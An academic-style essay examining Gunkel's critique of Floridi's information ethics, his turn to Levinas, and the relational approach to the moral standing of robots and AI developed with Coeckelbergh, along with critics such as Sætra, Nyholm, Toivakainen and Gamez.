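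Floridi uses Heidegger's term Dasein for almost the opposite purpose. He likens it to the "mere being-there" of an informational entity, which is a loose use of the term but far from treating being as uniquely human. He also calls existentialist views like Heidegger's "too anthropocentric", and he holds that a universe with nobody to judge it would still have moral value. On the Platonic view he favours, value does not depend on the arrival of "a rather late-coming, new mammalian species". He may be wrong about this, since he does not prove his first principle that being is good, but the footnote gives no reason to think he is.

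Floridi also answers a related objection, that human convention decides which processes count as moral actions, which he calls a dangerous relativism. One of his examples is a computerised anti-aircraft gun that went out of control during a South African army exercise in 2007 and killed nine soldiers. He doubts that what happened is a matter of interpretation. This helps him only a little against Gunkel, because it is a reminder that people can discover facts they did not make, but doesn't establish that the worth of a stone is one of them.

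Human purposes do enter information ethics at one point, the choice of a level of abstraction, which Floridi says people always make for some goal. A child can treat his father's shoes as ships, but that description is useless to anyone who wants to reach America. People likewise choose to describe everything as information for their own reasons. Their choice affects which features they notice, not whether a thing has them. Floridi compares this to chemistry, where describing water as H2O does not make its composition depend on the chemist.

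What Floridi says about people better supports the charge that his ethics is human-centred. He describes humans as the only ones fully responsible for the future of the infosphere, makes them its stewards, and treats their dignity as absolute, while the minimal claims of other things can be overridden. Stewardship is mainly a burden, and it falls on humans because they are able to carry it. Absolute dignity is a privilege, but it comes from Floridi's ranking of entities, and he could give it up without changing his view that existing is enough to count morally.

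## The alternative Gunkel draws from Levinas

Gunkel closes his case against information ethics in the 2013 article by calling for an approach that does more than invert the old one, does not absorb others into a single scheme, and can respond to whatever the categories "agent" and "patient" leave out. Because Floridi bases his ethics on being, Gunkel adds that the new approach should be "otherwise than being", a phrase from the title of a book by Emmanuel Levinas.

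Levinas (1906–1995), a French philosopher born in Lithuania, held that ethics comes before every other branch of philosophy, including the study of what exists. His central term is the "face", the way another being makes a moral demand on us before we have classified it. If a stranger collapses in front of you, you have to respond, even if only by walking past, before you have formed any view of what sort of being he is.

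### What Levinas offers

Birch objected that someone always sets the test for moral consideration, but Levinas sets no test. He calls the ethical relation "a foundation and not a superstructure", meaning that it does not depend on first finding out anything about the other, such as whether a stranger has a mind. Gunkel even treats our ignorance of other minds as a condition of ethics, because another being is always more than we can grasp.

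Floridi also avoids the problem of other minds, because his criterion for moral consideration is existence, and we can tell that a thing exists without knowing whether it has a mind. On this point Levinas improves on Singer but not obviously on Floridi, unless using a criterion that everything meets is still worse than using none.

Levinas also gives Gunkel an answer to the complaint about inversion. Floridi keeps the pair of agent and patient and puts the patient first. For Levinas, the encounter comes before these roles and assigns them. On his account, a person becomes a responsible self because someone else has already interrupted them, rather than starting out self-contained and later deciding to be kind. In his review of *The Machine Question*, Allen quotes Gunkel's aim of finding a patiency "not derived from or the mere counterpart of agency".

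But an encounter still has two sides, and Gunkel concedes that from one perspective Levinas seems to offer another patient-oriented ethics. Levinas may be right about how people come to feel responsible, but it is less clear what this changes when somebody has to act, because one party still acts and another bears the result.

Levinas's approach answers the complaint about centres more directly than it answers the others. Levinas wants us to respond to a particular other rather than to an instance of humanity, life or information. This response doesn't depend on any shared property, so the theory has no centre, and Gunkel calls it "eccentric".

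This freedom from categories also makes Levinas's ethics harder to apply. Jacques Derrida described Levinas's thought as "an Ethics without law and without concept", and Gunkel accepts the description. Floridi can say that the boy who stones the abandoned cars does something mildly wrong, but Levinas offers no rule for deciding whether the boy has any obligation to the cars.

### Only humans have a face

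Gunkel concludes that Levinas fails as well, because the other in his work is always human. He quotes the critic Jeffrey Nealon, who complains that Levinas finds ethical response only in the human face and voice. Gunkel adds that for Levinas a machine has no face, even if it has an interface. Levinas's ethics was supposed to require no shared property, but it requires the other to be human, which makes it far narrower than Floridi's.

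Gunkel follows the philosopher Matthew Calarco in using Levinas's own ideas to argue against his anthropocentrism. In *Zoographies* (2008), Calarco argued that Levinas was "dogmatically anthropocentric" but that this was inconsistent with the logic of his own thought. If we do not know where the face begins and ends, we have to allow "that anything might take on a face". Calarco imagines a reader who finds this absurd and asks whether insects, dirt, hair, fingernails and ecosystems could have a claim on us too, and he embraces that implication.

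Gunkel objects that Calarco's list contains no tools or machines, and he concludes that machines are the exception to Calarco's universal consideration. He reads too much into the list. Calarco attributes it to an imagined critic, and it ends with "and so on", which Gunkel left out in 2013 but included when he quoted the passage at length in *The Symptom of Ethics* (Gunkel 2022). Gunkel can fairly say that Calarco neglected machines, but Calarco's principle does not exclude them, because if anything might take on a face, then a machine might.

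The 2013 article ends without a criterion. Gunkel says at the start that he will answer the machine question in the affirmative, yet he concludes that it has no simple yes-or-no answer. These statements are consistent if "affirmative" means only that nobody has given a good reason to exclude machines, which is weaker than showing that we owe them anything. He ends by asking how philosophers came to define agents and patients as they did, and whom those definitions exclude.

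Some readers will object that ethics needs answers. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, describes Gunkel's response in his review of the book, *David J. Gunkel* (Coeckelbergh 2012). Gunkel borrows Descartes's idea of a provisional morality, in which we can follow moral guidelines as long as we remain ready to revise them. This is sensible, but Floridi could accept it too.

In *The Symptom of Ethics*, Gunkel criticizes Floridi more harshly, calling his approach "moral totalitarianism". He argues that even information ethics excludes something, namely "nothing". A reviewer asked why excluding "nothing" is a moral problem. Gunkel replies that this "nothing" is the theory's "symptom", a term he takes from the philosopher Slavoj Žižek for whatever a system must leave out to be a system. The reviewer's objection is stronger than Gunkel's reply, because an exclusion can wrong only something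 that exists.

Gunkel also complains in the essay that Floridi and the followers of Levinas share "the same claim to inclusiveness". He turns to Žižek for an ethics that would start from what a moral system leaves out instead of trying to include everything.

### When the turn began

Gunkel was looking for an alternative by 2007, although the order of his argument suggests that he turned to Levinas only after finding information ethics wanting. His essay "Thinking Otherwise: Ethics, Technology and Other Subjects", published that year, already followed a similar course. It used animal ethics to question human-centred morality, criticised recent attempts to include machines, and proposed a way of thinking about others outside the usual concepts. He also published a book with the same main title in 2007, and in the 2013 article he cites it for the claim that inversion leaves a system intact.

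So Gunkel already objected to inversion in general, and wanted an alternative, at least five years before *The Machine Question*. Floridi, who had been publishing on information ethics since 1999, may still have influenced him. But the critique in the book and the article cannot be what first led Gunkel to look for an alternative.

Gunkel's critique of Floridi supports his turn to Levinas. Someone can always answer an objection to Singer by proposing a wider circle of moral concern. Floridi has already drawn the widest one, so if his theory still fails, the problem must be drawing circles at all. The step to Levinas is therefore only as strong as the objections to Floridi. The best of these, the one about centres, also requires the premise that we wrong a being by describing it through what it shares with others, which is close to what Levinas already believed.

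### From the face to the relation

In the 2013 article, Gunkel quotes Coeckelbergh's view that moral standing is "about us and about the relation between us and the entity". The two philosophers went on to develop a relational approach, on which moral standing arises in relations with others and does not derive from their properties. They give an overview in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (Gunkel and Coeckelbergh 2025). They reject what Coeckelbergh calls the properties approach, which has three steps:

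1. Whatever has a certain property, P, thereby has a certain moral status.
2. This particular entity has P.
3. So it has that moral status.

For Singer, P is the capacity to suffer. A recent example is Jeff Sebo, who argues in *The Moral Circle* (2025) that an AI system could deserve moral consideration if it is sentient, or even if there is a high probability that it is. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, who cite Sebo, question how we know that P is the right property and how we know that a given entity has it.

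Information ethics is the limiting case, in which P is being itself. The second step is then true of every entity, so nobody has to detect P, and the only remaining doubt is about the first step, which rests on Floridi's principle that being is good. Floridi also follows the properties approach when he ranks things, since he holds that what an entity is determines how much moral value it has.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh argue that people first respond to others in particular social settings, and in doing so already treat some as mattering and others as mere things. They "find" the properties that seem to justify this treatment only afterwards. Industrial farming, for example, treats animals as raw material for food and clothing, and a person who encounters animals only in that form is unlikely to ask what people owe them.

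Gunkel comes to this view through Levinas and Derrida, while Coeckelbergh puts more weight on language and culture. Coeckelbergh argues that our words, social relations and technologies have already shaped how a robot appears to us by the time we ask about its status. He has also argued that people partly create moral status by declaring it.

Being still has a role in the theory, because nobody can stand in a relation to something that does not exist in any sense. But existence only makes moral standing possible, whereas for Floridi existing is enough to have some moral standing.

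Moving from Levinas to social relations also changes the theory more than the shared vocabulary suggests. For Levinas, the other makes a demand on me whatever my society thinks. In the 2025 chapter, the moral status of an AI system is a "socially constructed recognition" that depends on its place in human life. Critics including Vincent Müller, Kęstutis Mosakas and Anna Puzio have therefore warned of relativism. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they are pluralists, who think communities have to establish and keep renewing standards together. They add that an established moral status is a social fact that no individual can change at will.

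This shows that not just anything goes within a community, but it gives little protection to those the whole community agrees to exclude. In a slave-owning society, the low status of slaves was a social fact too. The two philosophers want to criticise such exclusions, and they can do so using Levinas's view that an enslaved person makes a demand on the owner whether or not anyone recognises it. But then at least that demand does not depend on social recognition.

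They also list inclusiveness among the strengths of their approach. Three years earlier, Gunkel had said that the fault Floridi and the followers of Levinas share is claiming to be inclusive.

### Whose face, and who decides

In his 2012 review, Coeckelbergh, who later wrote with Gunkel, complains that Gunkel suggests machines can have a face without explaining what this would mean. A list of criteria would defeat the purpose, but Gunkel could have described actual encounters between people and machines. Coeckelbergh also asks how a machine is vulnerable and what violence anyone could do to it. People worry about animals partly because they know how animals get hurt, and in 2012 few had comparable experience of intelligent robots.

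Floridi can answer the question about violence because, on his definition of harm, damaging or impoverishing a machine harms it. Gunkel gave up that answer when he gave up information ethics, and Levinas does not provide another.

Coeckelbergh's other complaint is about Gunkel's use of "we". Near the end of the book, Gunkel writes that "we, and we alone, are responsible" for deciding how far morality reaches, though he had criticised human beings for appointing themselves the judges of who counts. Coeckelbergh replies that moral standing arises from conditions that nobody fully controls. The 2025 chapter includes this point but still makes moral status depend partly on "how we decide to respond".

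Sætra (2021) makes a similar objection in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*. He argues that if robots gain moral standing through how humans relate to them, humans are back at the centre. A review of *Robot Rights* published by the LSE likewise points out that the encounter needs a human subject who experiences it.

Gunkel has largely accepted the description. He answers that morality is a human undertaking, and that one might as well fault physics for depending on human concepts. This is a fair defence of any theory against the complaint that humans wrote it, and it also answers his own footnote on Heidegger. But Sætra's charge goes further. A stone would have some worth in a universe without people on Floridi's theory, whereas on the relational approach it is hard to see how it could have any unless some other being stood in the right relation to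 it.

Sætra also warns of absurd results in edge cases. One such case would be two identical robots, one of which a family has grown fond of while the other is still in its crate. If standing depends on relations, the first may have a claim that the second lacks. This seems tolerable for robots, but it would be monstrous to say that an orphan may lack a claim because no family has grown fond of them.

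Two other critics think that Gunkel has taken Levinas in the wrong direction. Toivakainen (2016), in *Machines and the face of ethics*, agrees that Levinas leads away from ethics built around a centre. But he argues that Gunkel distorts our relation to artefacts, which are tied to us in a way that other people and living animals are not. He suspects that the wish to give artefacts a face expresses a fantasy of avoiding responsibility. The suspicion has some basis, since a manufacturer might well prefer the public to discuss what it owes a robot rather than what the manufacturer owes the public. But this does not show that robots can have no moral claim on us, and Gunkel would ask why being made should matter so much.

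Gamez (2022), in *A Friendly Critique of Levinasian Machine Ethics*, is more sympathetic. He likes the idea of putting moral demands before facts about what things are, but argues that Gunkel would have to follow Levinas more closely to make it work. He thinks the result would be undesirable in an economy that runs on digital surveillance. If a demand binds people before they may ask what is making it, a company can build a device that pleads with its owner not to cancel a subscription. Gamez prefers an ethics of design that changes the forms of moral life we share. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh do not discuss either critic in the 2025 chapter.

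### Do properties come back?

They do discuss the objection that the relational approach still depends on properties. Sætra argues that how we relate to something depends on what it is like, and that relationalism is therefore a version of the properties approach. For example, people treat a talking robot differently from a toaster because the robot talks.

Sven Nyholm responds to Gunkel in *Humans and Robots* (2020), in a passage that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote. He thinks Gunkel is probably right that we do not usually list someone's properties before working out what consideration they deserve. But he says it does not follow that properties, especially mental ones, play no important part in determining what treatment is appropriate.

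Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never meant to get rid of properties, only to change the role properties play. In their view, we have access to a thing's properties only as they appear to us within a relation, never to the thing as it is in itself. They think the properties that seem to ground our respect are ones we have projected onto those we already respect.

This is a reasonable answer to Sætra, who says that properties shape relations, because it accepts that they do so through how they appear to us. It does not answer Nyholm, who asks what makes a treatment right, not how people arrive at it. Suppose a surgeon operates on a newborn without anaesthetic, believing that newborns feel no pain. The surgeon is wrong about a property of the baby, and the mistake matters however the hospital's staff regard babies. Gunkel could reply that the baby cried, and that the surgeon was able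 to ignore the cry only because of a theory about who can suffer. That would be a good reason to distrust such theories, but the cry matters so much because the baby really is in pain.

### Another inversion

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that their approach inverts the usual order, because they derive what a thing is from how we already treat it, whereas standard theories derive how we ought to treat it from what it is. They also turn Sætra's objection around by calling the properties approach "a camouflaged variety of relationalism". Yet Gunkel's first criticism of Floridi was that inverting a pair of terms leaves the system unchanged. According to Coeckelbergh's review, Gunkel also dismissed social constructivism, the view that agency and patiency are products of social practice, as a mere conceptual inversion in *The Machine Question*. The 2025 chapter comes close to this view.

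Deconstruction, the method Gunkel takes from Derrida, suggests a defence that the two philosophers do not offer in the chapter. The method first inverts a pair of opposed concepts, then introduces a new concept that does not fit within the old pair. Allen reports that Gunkel wanted to go beyond "shaking things up" to "the irruptive emergence of a new concept". Gunkel could then say that Floridi stopped at inversion, while the relational approach goes on to introduce a new concept.

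For this to work, the approach needs a new concept, and the best candidate is the relation. But in most of the chapter, relations explain moral standing and standing explains properties, so the chapter keeps the old terms and reverses their order. Coeckelbergh's idea that we partly create moral status by declaring it comes closer to providing a new concept. On that account, standing is neither a fact we discover about a thing nor a private decision about it.

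The defence would also help Floridi. If inversion can be a useful first step, starting with the patient is not a fault in his theory, and Gunkel would have to show that Floridi stops there. Floridi could reply that he goes further, since in his theory every agent is also a patient.
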